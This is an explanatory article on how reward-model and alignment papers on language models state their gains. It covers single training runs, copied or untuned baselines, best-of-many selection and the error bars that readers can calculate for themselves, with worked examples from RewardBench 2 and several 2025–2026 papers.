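# How reward-model and alignment papers report gains: single runs, chosen baselines and inflated improvements

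## What a results table in a reward-model paper claims

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score estimating how much people would like that response. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants and to choose among candidate answers. Alignment methods, a broader category, use such scores, or the human preferences behind them, to change how a language model responds. Researchers who propose a new reward model or alignment method usually support it with a table in which it beats some older methods, called baselines, by a few percentage points. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) describes this as a habit throughout machine learning, where papers report gains of one or two points from a single run and seldom estimate the uncertainty.

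A lead of that size may come from a better method, a lucky training run, picking the best of several runs, or a poorly tuned baseline. To tell these apart, a reader first needs to know what the numbers measure.

### How developers train and score a reward model

The training data consist of pairs. Annotators, or a language model standing in for them, read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one, which the field calls the chosen response; the other is the rejected response. Developers then take an existing language model, the base model, and give it a final layer that outputs a single number, written r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts two such scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

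$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotators' choice. It is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the rejected response leads by 2, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

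Adding 100 to every score would not change the result of either formula, so the raw scores of two reward models share no common scale. Evaluators therefore look only at the order of the scores. They take test pairs in which one response is known to be better and run the reward model on each response separately. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, regardless of the size of the gap. Random scoring is right half the time.

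### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which became the standard test of this kind. It holds 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections: Chat (358 prompts), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). The designers looked for pairs whose difference can be checked. In the coding part of Reasoning, for example, the rejected response is a buggy version of the correct one. The headline score averages the section scores, so a Chat prompt counts on average four times as much as a Reasoning prompt. The original headline score also included a fifth section, drawn from older preference test sets, at half weight.

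High scores have since become common. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page, an entry in a database of benchmarks, marks the test as saturated, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page marks the successor as not saturated. For that successor Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder. Each prompt normally comes with four responses, only one of them right, so random scoring gets 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused ones from real people's conversations with chatbots. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The 1,865 prompts fall into six domains:

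| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | The answer that is on topic |
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | Refusal or compliance, whichever suits the request |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer over any wrong one, where several are correct |

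Ties has its own scoring rule, which also accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. The headline score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so a prompt in a small domain affects it more than a prompt in a large one. Getting 19 more prompts right in precise instruction following raises that domain's score by about 12 points and the headline score by 2. The same headline gain from Focus would take 59 more correct prompts. A reader who sees only the headline score cannot tell which domain improved.

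### When the table is about a policy

Many alignment papers report on the policy, the language model that a reward model is used to train or steer. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights. Malik and colleagues used N = 16.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

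Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward, equal to β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The prompt-only term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so Lambert and colleagues could rank DPO models on RewardBench alongside ordinary reward models.

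Researchers often score a finished policy by its win rate against a fixed reference model. A language model judge compares the two models' responses to each prompt and picks one, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the policy's response. The win rate therefore depends on the choice of reference model and judge. Whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy is a separate question.

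### An invented table, and four ways to state its gain

The following results are invented. Suppose a benchmark of response pairs, with a chance level of 50%, and one training run for each method.

| Method (invented) | Accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 1 |
| New method | 92 | 1 |

An author can describe the gap between these rows in at least four ways, all arithmetically correct.

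| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 92 − 90 | 2 points |
| Relative gain | 2 ÷ 90 | 2.2% |
| Error reduction | 2 ÷ (100 − 90) | 20% |
| Gain above chance | 2 ÷ (90 − 50) | 5% |

The absolute difference is the simplest way to report a gain, but it doesn't show how much room there was for improvement. A two-point gain from 50% to 52% accuracy leaves a model barely better than guessing, while the same gain from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of the remaining errors.

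A relative gain looks larger when the baseline is low. A 2-point gain on a baseline of 20, for example, is a 10% relative gain. Relative gains are also easy to mistake for points when the scores are themselves percentages. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 15.5% from one stage of a base model's training. The RewardBench scores are 72.9 and 84.2, a difference of 11.3 points. The gain is large either way, but a reader who takes 15.5% for points overestimates it by more than a third. Writers can also make the opposite mistake and present points as a relative gain. The blogger stephantul, in *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*, warns against calling a rise from 72% to 80% accuracy "8% better".

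Of the four figures, error reduction makes a gain over a strong baseline look most impressive, and more so the closer the baseline is to 100%. MeasuringU's *Three Types of Percentages* gives a speech recognition example in which accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. Errors fall by 20%, as in the invented table, but the gain is half as many points. There is a case for the measure, since users do encounter a fifth fewer errors, and stephantul recommends reporting it together with the raw scores. However, error reduction is calculated as if 100% were reachable. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling at 60 to 70% on the preference test sets that researchers used before RewardBench, because the human annotators disagreed with one another.

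The figure above chance subtracts the accuracy expected from random guessing, so it depends on the benchmark's format. A rise from 90 to 92 is a 5% gain with two responses per prompt, where chance is 50%, but a 3.1% gain with four, where chance is 25%. The figure also wrongly treats chance as the lowest possible score. Some reward models score below 50% on Chat Hard, apparently because the rejected responses there look good on the surface.

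All four figures are calculated from the same two numbers. Choosing a different figure changes how large the gain sounds, but gives no evidence about whether it would happen again.

### What would change if the team did it all again

If the team behind the invented table started over with the same two methods, the scores would probably not be exactly 90 and 92 again. The reasons for this call for different remedies.

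One source of variation in a model's score is the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. With a new seed, the added output layer starts from different random weights and the preference pairs arrive in a different order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, changed only the seed and held the data, settings, number of steps and benchmark fixed. The finished model always gave its most likely answer, so any remaining spread came from training. The variance was roughly twice that of the error bar papers usually quote. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines separate measures for the effects of initial weights and data order, and a third for how much a model's score varies between saved checkpoints near the end of a single run. The third takes far less compute than the others because it needs no second run.

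The evaluation seed fixes the random choices that a trained model makes while it generates answers. The seed matters for models that generate text, such as a policy under test or a judge that reasons in text before its verdict, but it hardly matters for an ordinary reward model, which gives a fixed response practically the same score each time. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested trained models on 30 mathematics problems under three evaluation seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each score was already an average over 32 attempts per problem.

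A "±" in a results table can show variation between repeated evaluations of the same model or between separate training runs, and the reader has to check which. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports standard deviations from repeated evaluations of the same checkpoints and warns that they do not estimate the variation between training seeds. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), on reward models for image editing, reports both kinds, using five evaluation seeds for the benchmark scores and three separate training runs for the gain from reinforcement learning.

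Scores also depend on the test items, because a benchmark is a finite sample of the prompts its designers could have used. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right, with no randomness in their answers. Another hundred questions could easily reverse the order. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports an evaluation whose ranking changed when he extended it from 36 samples to 500.

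Wang splits the total variance of a score into the variance between questions and the variance of the answers to a given question. Wang includes training seeds in the second part, since both can be measured by running again on the same questions. Keeping training seeds separate is more useful for reading a results table. Averaging over many evaluation seeds takes little compute, but it doesn't correct for a lucky training run. Repeating the training ten times and testing on the same benchmark doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of test items.

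*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) adds to this list the search for good settings, which can also turn out well or badly by luck. It recommends repeating the whole search along with everything else, which few teams could afford. Another problem is that the new method may get a search and the baseline may not.

### How a baseline can flatter the new method

The baseline's 90 in the invented table deserves as much suspicion as the new method's 92, because lowering the baseline by 2 points widens the gap as much as raising the new method's score by 2. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and their results show how much several of the usual faults change scores on RewardBench 2, although they were not studying unfair comparisons.

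An untuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. In one paper, models trained from the same base model on the same preference data scored between 49.8 and 63.5, depending only on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes over the data. The lowest score came from a plainly bad configuration. A more realistic comparison is between one pass and two at a sensible learning rate, which scored 60.0 and 63.5. One pass had long been standard practice, so a team could use one pass for its baseline, search more widely for settings for its own method, and report a 3.5-point gain without a better method. Some of that gain may be luck, since two models in the paper with identical listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1.

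Giving the baseline a weaker base model also inflates the reported gain. Trained on the same combined preference data, the best reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2, and the best built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of the same size, scored 72.8. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 base models and found that replacing the popular Llama models with the best alternative of similar size brought relative gains of 3% to 14%. If the new method starts from the better base and the baseline from the worse one, the difference between the bases appears in the table as part of the method's gain. Training the baseline on less data has the same effect. In Malik and colleagues' results, adding a second preference dataset raised the best score among Tulu-based reward models from 63.5 to 68.2.

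Mismeasurement is harder to spot because the baseline itself may be good. In *Consensus as Privileged Context*, the untrained starting model scored about 66 on a set of mathematics problems under the normal evaluation and 57.3 under a tighter limit on answer length. The paper applied the tighter limit to every method, so its comparison was fair. Applying it only to the starting model would have inflated the reported gain by almost nine points. Language models used as judges pose a similar risk, since their scores depend on whether the prompt asks them to rank the responses or rate each one separately. Malik and colleagues tried both and reported the better result for each model, which is a fair way to treat competing models.

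Copying a baseline's score from an older table avoids rerunning the baseline, but it assumes that both tables' scores were calculated the same way. The original RewardBench paper gives ArmoRM, its leading open model, a headline score of 89.0, which includes the fifth section at half weight. Ahrabian and colleagues, among others, average only the four main sections, which would put ArmoRM at 90.8. A new model with a four-section average of 91 would appear to beat the copied 89.0 by 2 points but would be ahead by only 0.2 on the same measure. Smaller mismatches occur even within a single paper. Malik and colleagues list 17 reward models in two tables, and some of the RewardBench 2 scores differ between the tables by up to 0.6 points, with no explanation.

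The last fault is leaving out a strong competitor, which readers cannot detect from the table alone. Malik and colleagues' best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8. A paper could beat it by 2 points, with equal tuning and careful measurement, and report every number correctly. But if its table omitted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, readers would not see that a model of the same size and family scored 84.1 in Malik and colleagues' list of top models.

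## What published papers report, and what they leave out

To judge a reported gain, a reader needs to know how many training runs produced it, how many settings the team tried for each method, who trained the baselines, and whether every method started from the same model and data. Results tables seldom include all of this. Some papers give the rest in a caption or an appendix, and others leave it out.

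Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how reporting practices vary, though they were hand-picked and cannot show how common any practice is. Two propose improvements on DPO. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective DPO, which drops the preference pairs that are hardest for a model to learn and trains on the rest. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, which gives a pair less influence if a small, unfavourable change to the policy's weights would sharply reduce its preference for the chosen response. *Joint Reward Modeling* presents JRM, a reward model for image editing that learns to write critiques during training but outputs only scores in use. The other two papers introduce benchmarks: RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, and *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests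 whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants.

| Paper | Training runs behind each main score | Uncertainty shown | Origin of baseline scores | Same base model and data? | Gains stated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of several (120 reward models in all) | None in the main score tables | Public models, tested by the team | Varied on purpose | Points |
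| Gao and colleagues | One score per method; three seeds in a preliminary experiment | None in the main table | Mostly copied from an older paper | Yes | Points, written as "%" |
| *Joint Reward Modeling* | One score per method; three extra reinforcement-learning runs for JRM | Standard deviation of those three runs | Part copied, part trained by the team | Only in an appendix and in the team's own controls | Points, sometimes written as "%" |
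| Cho and colleagues | One score per method; three extra runs each for GAPO and SimPO on one base model | A ± for those runs | Eight rows match Gao and colleagues' exactly | Same base model within each comparison | Points |
| Ma and colleagues | Mostly existing models; five trained for the paper | None in the main table | Tested by the team | No, many sizes and origins | Accuracy only |

### Baseline scores copied from older papers

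Gao and colleagues compare Selective DPO with twelve other methods on two starting models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They disclose that they took most of the other methods' scores from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO that ignores the starting model's probabilities. Copying the scores was arguably reasonable, because the starting models, preference data and benchmarks are the same and retraining every method would have taken many more runs.

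Copying scores leaves the team no control over how much those methods were tuned. It tried five learning rates for Selective DPO on each starting model. For WPO, a weighted version of DPO and the strongest rival in most columns of the table, it tried three on Llama. The copied scores reflect whatever tuning was done for the SimPO paper, and a reader has to check that paper to find out how much.

The same paper contains a fairer comparison. On two other starting models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the team trained SimPO, WPO and Selective DPO itself and tried three learning rates for each. It scored them on AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on 805 prompts. Selective DPO still had the highest raw win rate, but its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was only about level with those of the other two methods.

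Even when authors disclose copying, readers may not be able to tell which rows they copied. Gao and colleagues write that they reran SimPO on Llama, but their lists of training settings don't include that run. Their SimPO row for Llama also appears in Cho and colleagues' results, as do the rows for the starting model and six other methods. All 24 win rates in these rows match to the last digit. Independent training runs would not agree that closely, so both teams most likely took these numbers from the SimPO paper.

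*Joint Reward Modeling* gives an example of how much the same model's score can differ between two teams. It uses JRM to train an image editor, OmniGen2, by reinforcement learning. An earlier paper had reported a score of 6.28 for the untrained editor on GEdit-Bench, a test of image editing, and the JRM team measured 6.42. The 0.14 difference is close to the 0.18 by which JRM beat the team's own version without critiques. The paper sensibly puts the copied results in a separate block of the table and measures each gain from the starting score in the same block. Subtracting the copied 6.28 from JRM's final 7.42 would give a gain of 1.14 instead of 1.00.

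Copied tables can also leave out newer rivals. Cho and colleagues' table has one newer method, α-DPO, but neither WPO nor Selective DPO. For the Llama starting model, the two papers' results can be put together:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (in both papers) | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
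| GAPO | 25.0 | 23.7 | 30.3 |

GAPO leads SimPO, the next-best method in its own table, by 3.0 points on the length-controlled win rate. It leads Selective DPO by only 0.1 points on that measure and trails it by 1.6 points on the raw win rate. It keeps most of its large lead on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language model judge. The two teams may have run the evaluations differently, as with any copied comparison, but the combined table still shows that GAPO's AlpacaEval lead on this model depends on which methods are included.

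### Choosing the comparison for the headline

Gao and colleagues report in their abstract that Selective DPO improves on DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9–16%, by which they mean percentage points. The raw win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3% on Llama and from 12.5% to 28.9% on Mistral, relative gains of 63% and 131%. A reader who took the abstract's percentages as relative would underestimate the improvement.

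The size of the reported gain depends more on the choice of baseline and metric than on the unit. On the length-controlled win rate, Selective DPO gains 6.7 and 12.0 points over DPO, and 1.8 and 2.7 points over WPO. On Arena-Hard, it leads the best rival by 0.7 points on Llama and 0.3 on Mistral. A reader can therefore find a gain of 16 points or of less than one point in the same table, depending on which cells they compare.

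DPO is a fair baseline for the paper's stated aim, which is to test the principle that overly difficult pairs hurt training, not to propose the best possible algorithm. The natural comparison is DPO with and without the difficult pairs. The best evidence for the principle comes from a preliminary experiment, not the headline table. The researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO, used the same rate for the filtered version, and trained each with three seeds. Filtering helped on all four starting models and both datasets. Tuning only for the baseline puts the new method at a disadvantage, if anything, so this result is easier to believe than the lead over WPO.

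The team also used the preliminary experiment to decide what share of the pairs to keep, and chose the easiest 50% for the headline comparison. They scored that experiment on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with a reward model as the judge, and the headline table reports results on the same prompts with a different judge. Choosing a setting on the test prompts can inflate the test score. That may be why the lead over the best rival is smaller on Arena-Hard, whose prompts the team did not use to choose the setting, but it could also be because Arena-Hard tests different things.

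On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Mistral model scored 40.7 before preference training, 30.4 after ordinary DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO with 50% of the pairs. Gao and colleagues report this drop and attribute it partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead raised the score to 28.6, but the headline table contains only the 50% version. The paper doesn't show whether one Mistral model could achieve both the headline win rate and the better mathematics score.

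### When the base models differ

*Joint Reward Modeling* reports that JRM scored 85.1% on EditReward-Bench, a test of preferences between edited images. The strongest earlier reward model in its table, EditReward, scored 79.2%. But JRM used a newer and slightly larger base model, so the 5.9-point lead combines the effects of the method and the base model.

In an appendix, the team retrained JRM on the same base model as EditReward. JRM then scored 83.7%, and its lead over EditReward fell to 4.5 points. On a second benchmark, MMRB2, the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.7. Removing the better base model thus reduced each lead by about a quarter. The EditReward scores in this comparison are still copied, so differences in training or evaluation may account for some of the remaining lead.

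The control experiment avoids that problem. The team trained the same base model on the same 200,000 preference pairs without the critiques, and it scored 79.2%. Apart from random variation in training, the 5.9-point difference comes from adding the critiques.

JRM also has a setting that controls how much the critiques count in training, and the team could have picked a value that happened to score well. Readers can check this because the paper reports results for four values, not just the best one. The worst scored 83.2%, still 4.0 points above the version without critiques, so a lucky choice of setting cannot explain the result.

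### Repeating the new method but not its rivals

*Joint Reward Modeling* provides more repetition for its reinforcement-learning results than for most of its others, but it shows repeats only for its own reward model, JRM, and not for the other reward models. In the main table, training OmniGen2 with JRM raised its score by 1.00 on GEdit-Bench and by 0.50 on ImageEdit-Bench, another editing test. When the training was repeated with three seeds, the gains averaged 0.95 and 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04.

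A reader can therefore conclude that training with JRM reliably improves this editor. It is less certain that JRM is better than the alternatives, because that also depends on how much their results vary. In the main table, the version without critiques gained 0.82 on GEdit-Bench and 0.23 on ImageEdit-Bench. If we use JRM's average rather than its main-table score, it leads that version by 0.13 on GEdit-Bench and 0.25 on ImageEdit-Bench. The ImageEdit-Bench lead is about six times JRM's standard deviation and would be hard to attribute to chance. The GEdit-Bench lead is about twice the standard deviation, and an unusually low score for the version without critiques could account for much of it.

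The paper also tests a version trained on plain image descriptions instead of critiques. It gained 0.89 on GEdit-Bench, one standard deviation below JRM's average. This benchmark therefore gives little support to the claim that critiques work better, though the ImageEdit result (0.32 against 0.48) is more convincing.

The paper averages each benchmark score over five evaluation seeds, which does not reduce this uncertainty about training. The stated reason for not reporting full confidence intervals is that reinforcement learning, which used 32 GPUs, needs a lot of compute. That reason is weaker for the reward model, JRM, which takes 40 to 50 GPU-hours to train. The paper reports no repeated training runs for it.

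Cho and colleagues repeated both sides of one comparison. On Mistral-7B they trained GAPO and SimPO with three additional seeds each, and they report these runs separately from the main table:

| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | GAPO | SimPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | 35.7 | 32.1 | 3.6 |
| Three additional seeds | 34.51 ± 0.72 | 31.44 ± 1.37 | 3.07 |

Keeping the additional runs separate is useful because a team may have seen the main result before settling on its method and settings. Both methods scored lower in the new runs, and GAPO still led, but by about half a point less. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as is usual, a 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 0.2 to 5.9 points. Three runs per method therefore suggest that GAPO is better than SimPO on this model, but they are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

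The other comparisons in the main table have no such support. GAPO leads α-DPO by 0.8 points on the instruction-tuned Llama model and by 0.6 on Gemma. If training runs on those models vary as much as they did on Mistral, a repeat could easily reverse leads this small. The same applies to a test in which the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 20% of the training pairs. GAPO scored 27.83, and Dr. DPO, a method designed for such errors, scored 27.44.

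### Intervals a reader can calculate

Readers can easily estimate some uncertainty even when a paper doesn't report it. Benchmark accuracy is the proportion of prompts a model gets right, so readers can calculate its sampling error from the accuracy and the number of prompts.

Ma and colleagues test 22 reward models on 2,830 prompts in three domains, and their main results table gives accuracies without confidence intervals. Gemini-3-Flash has the highest accuracy, 75.94% on the 989 lifestyle prompts. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 73.2% to 78.5%. In the society and culture domain, Gemini-3-Flash leads a much smaller model, internlm2-7b-reward, by 75.51% to 74.95%, a difference of 6 prompts out of 1,074. The table prints the higher score in bold, but a difference this small doesn't establish which model is better in this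 domain.

The paper's broader conclusion, that reward models struggle with personal preferences, doesn't depend on such small differences. The headline figure, 75.94%, is the highest of the 66 scores in the table, so choosing it works against the paper's argument. The same model averages 74.8% over all 2,830 prompts.

The 75.94% in the abstract measures how often a reward model correctly guesses what a particular user wants without seeing that user's history. In the standard setup, the model sees only the question and the responses, even though the right answer depends on the user. Ma and colleagues explain that ordinary reward models are not trained to use such histories and that adding them in raw form made the results worse. A reader of the abstract could easily mistake the figure for a measure of how well a model uses personal information.

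The team trained the five personalized reward models in the table itself. Some of these methods are meant to learn from several questions by the same user, but the benchmark has only one per user, so the team had to adapt them. One of them, PAL, scored between 48.8% and 51.5%, no better than guessing. This score may reflect the adaptation more than the method, and a later paper that copied it as a baseline would be comparing its own results with chance.

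### Reporting the best of many runs

Malik and colleagues trained their 120 reward models to find out how the base model, the data and the settings affect the score on RewardBench 2. They summarize the results in a table with one row for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data. Each row gives the best model "across hyperparameters and seeds". This helps a developer who wants to know how good a reward model of each kind can get, but it is a poor guide to what a single new run would score. In the earlier example of an untuned baseline, the best of nine configurations scored 63.5 and the median was 60.0.

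The team also did most of its early search on Tulu 3 8B SFT and tried only the best settings on the 70-billion-parameter models. More attempts give more chances of a high score, so the Tulu model's score in the table is probably a little too high. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher anyway, which makes that finding safer. But a lucky run could explain smaller differences, such as the gap between the best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (73.3) and the best built on Llama (72.8). The table does not give the number of attempts behind either score.

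The PPO results involve more selection. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, tried various settings, and reported the best checkpoint saved during training. They note that their best PPO policy outperforms Tulu 3 8B DPO, a released model trained on the same preference data, with an average score of 60.7 against 60.3 over nine tasks.

The paper lists all 17 policies, so a reader can check how much this lead depends on choosing the best one. Nine of them were trained with a reasonably good reward model that matched the policy in lineage and training data. These nine average 60.1, slightly below the DPO model, and only two beat it. PPO clearly improved on the starting policy, which scored 54.1, but the lead over DPO comes from choosing the best of the nine. The paper's more cautious statement, that PPO with any decent reward model roughly matches DPO, describes the results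 better.

Selection can also put a team's own models at a disadvantage. One team tried two prompts with each judge model and kept the better one. Its own reward models take no such prompt, so they had no second chance at a good score.

Malik and colleagues disclose all three choices, so readers know to expect a lower score from a new run. If the table gave the same scores without mentioning hyperparameters and seeds, the upward bias would be just as large, but most readers would take each row for an ordinary training run and wouldn't know to allow for it. The size of the expected drop depends on the number of attempts, so a paper that reports its best result should also give that number.

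## How chance and selection can produce a gain

A reader can estimate how easily chance could have produced a 2-point lead, even when a paper gives no error bars. Part of the error depends on the number of test items. The rest depends on how much training runs differ and how many runs the team chose from. If the paper reports neither, the reader can try plausible values for both.

### The sampling error of a score

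Each benchmark prompt gives a result of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). If a model would get a share p of all such prompts right, a single result has variance p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent prompts divides this by n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The invented table, with the baseline at 90 and the new method at 92, gave no benchmark size, but if the benchmark has 1,000 pairs, the baseline's score has a standard error of 0.95 points, or about ±1.9 points at 95%. Halving that error would take four times as many pairs.

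The headline score of RewardBench 2 needs one more step, because it is an unweighted mean of K = 6 domain scores. The variances of independent scores add up, and dividing their sum by K divides the variance by K²:

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}$$

One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and released, allenai/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, has a headline score of 72.8. Its domain scores give these standard errors:

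| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error (points) | Share of the headline variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 | 3% |
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Math | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 24% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 | 29% |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 | 33% |

The six variances add up to 0.00538. Dividing by 36 and taking the square root gives 0.0122, so the headline score has a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% interval of ±2.4, from 70.4 to 75.2.

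The three smallest domains hold 24% of the prompts but contribute 86% of the variance. Putting 72.8% and all 1,865 prompts into the simple formula would give a standard error of 1.0 points, which is too low. New prompts would also lower the standard error most if they were added to the small domains. Doubling Ties would take 102 new prompts and cut the standard error from 1.22 to 1.12 points, while doubling Focus would take 495 and cut it only to 1.21.

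This calculation treats each Ties prompt as right or wrong, but the actual scoring rule combines several criteria. If each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1, the right-or-wrong formula gives the largest variance possible for that average, so the estimated standard error may be slightly high. It can't be far too high, because the other five domains alone would give a standard error of 1.0 points.

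The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Suppose a benchmark has 30 mathematics problems and the model attempts each one 32 times. If it always solves half of the problems and always fails the other half, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new problems. The standard error is then 9.1 points, but treating the 960 answers as independent gives 1.6. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns against this mistake. The mistake may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An interval printed as ±1 point should then be about ±1.7 to ±2.5.

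### Comparing two models on the same items

Five other reward models in Malik and colleagues' list of top models have headline scores between 70.4 and 75.2, but that doesn't make them equally good. Each score has its own error, and because all the models judged the same prompts, an unusually hard set would also lower every score together. A paired comparison accounts for this shared effect by looking only at the items on which two models differ.

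Let b be the number of items that only the new model gets right, c the number that only the baseline gets right, and n the total. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the lead. The lead and its standard error are:

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The second term under the root is usually tiny, so the error depends mainly on b + c, the number of items on which the models disagree. In the invented table with 1,000 pairs, the new method gets 20 more pairs right than the baseline. Several combinations of b and c fit that result:

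| Only the new method right | Only the baseline right | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 72 | 1.28 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.89 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

The first row shows the result expected if the models' mistakes were unrelated. The new method would then get 92% of the baseline's 100 failures right, and the baseline would get 90% of the new method's 80 failures right. The standard error calculated from the two models' separate variances is also 1.28 points, so pairing doesn't narrow the interval. Real models usually fail on many of the same items, especially if they share a base model and training data, so they disagree on fewer items, as in the lower rows, and the interval narrows. Pairing would widen the interval only if the models tended to fail on different items, and even if they never failed on the same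 item, the standard error would be only 1.34 points.

The same reasoning shows how many items a benchmark needs. By convention, a lead is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true lead must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Detecting a rise from 90% to 92% would therefore take about 3,200 items if the models' mistakes were unrelated, 1,560 if the models disagreed on 8% of the items, and 780 if they disagreed on 4%. *evalci* includes a calculator for this. Its documentation cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues, which found that standard-sized test sets in language research were too small to detect many of the effects that papers reported as significant.

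Miller recommended paired comparisons for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and Wang, cited earlier, showed that they can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones. But they require results for each item, and most tables report only totals. Suppose two reward models on RewardBench 2 each have a standard error of 1.2 points. If their errors are uncorrelated, one must lead by 3.4 points for the difference to be significant. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it must lead by 2.4. Readers can't tell which figure applies without the item-level results, but in either case a 1-point lead on this benchmark is weak evidence.

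### Adding the variation between training runs

A paired comparison tests two finished models. A paper usually makes a claim about two methods, and a new run of either method would produce a different model. Let σ be the standard deviation of a method's score between training runs that differ only in their seed. For one run of each method, the variance of the lead becomes roughly:

$$SE(d)^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{baseline}}^2$$

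If σ is 1 point for both methods in the middle row of the table above, the standard error of the lead rises from 0.89 to 1.67 points, and the 95% interval widens from 0.3 to 3.7 points to −1.3 to 5.3 points. The 2-point lead is then significant as a comparison of the two finished models but not of the two methods. The 1.67 figure is a little too high, because some of the spread between runs consists of changes on individual items, which the paired error already partly includes.

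Repeating the training reduces the last two terms. If a team trains each method n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n) on a fixed set of test items. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gain δ must again be 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for n gives:

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

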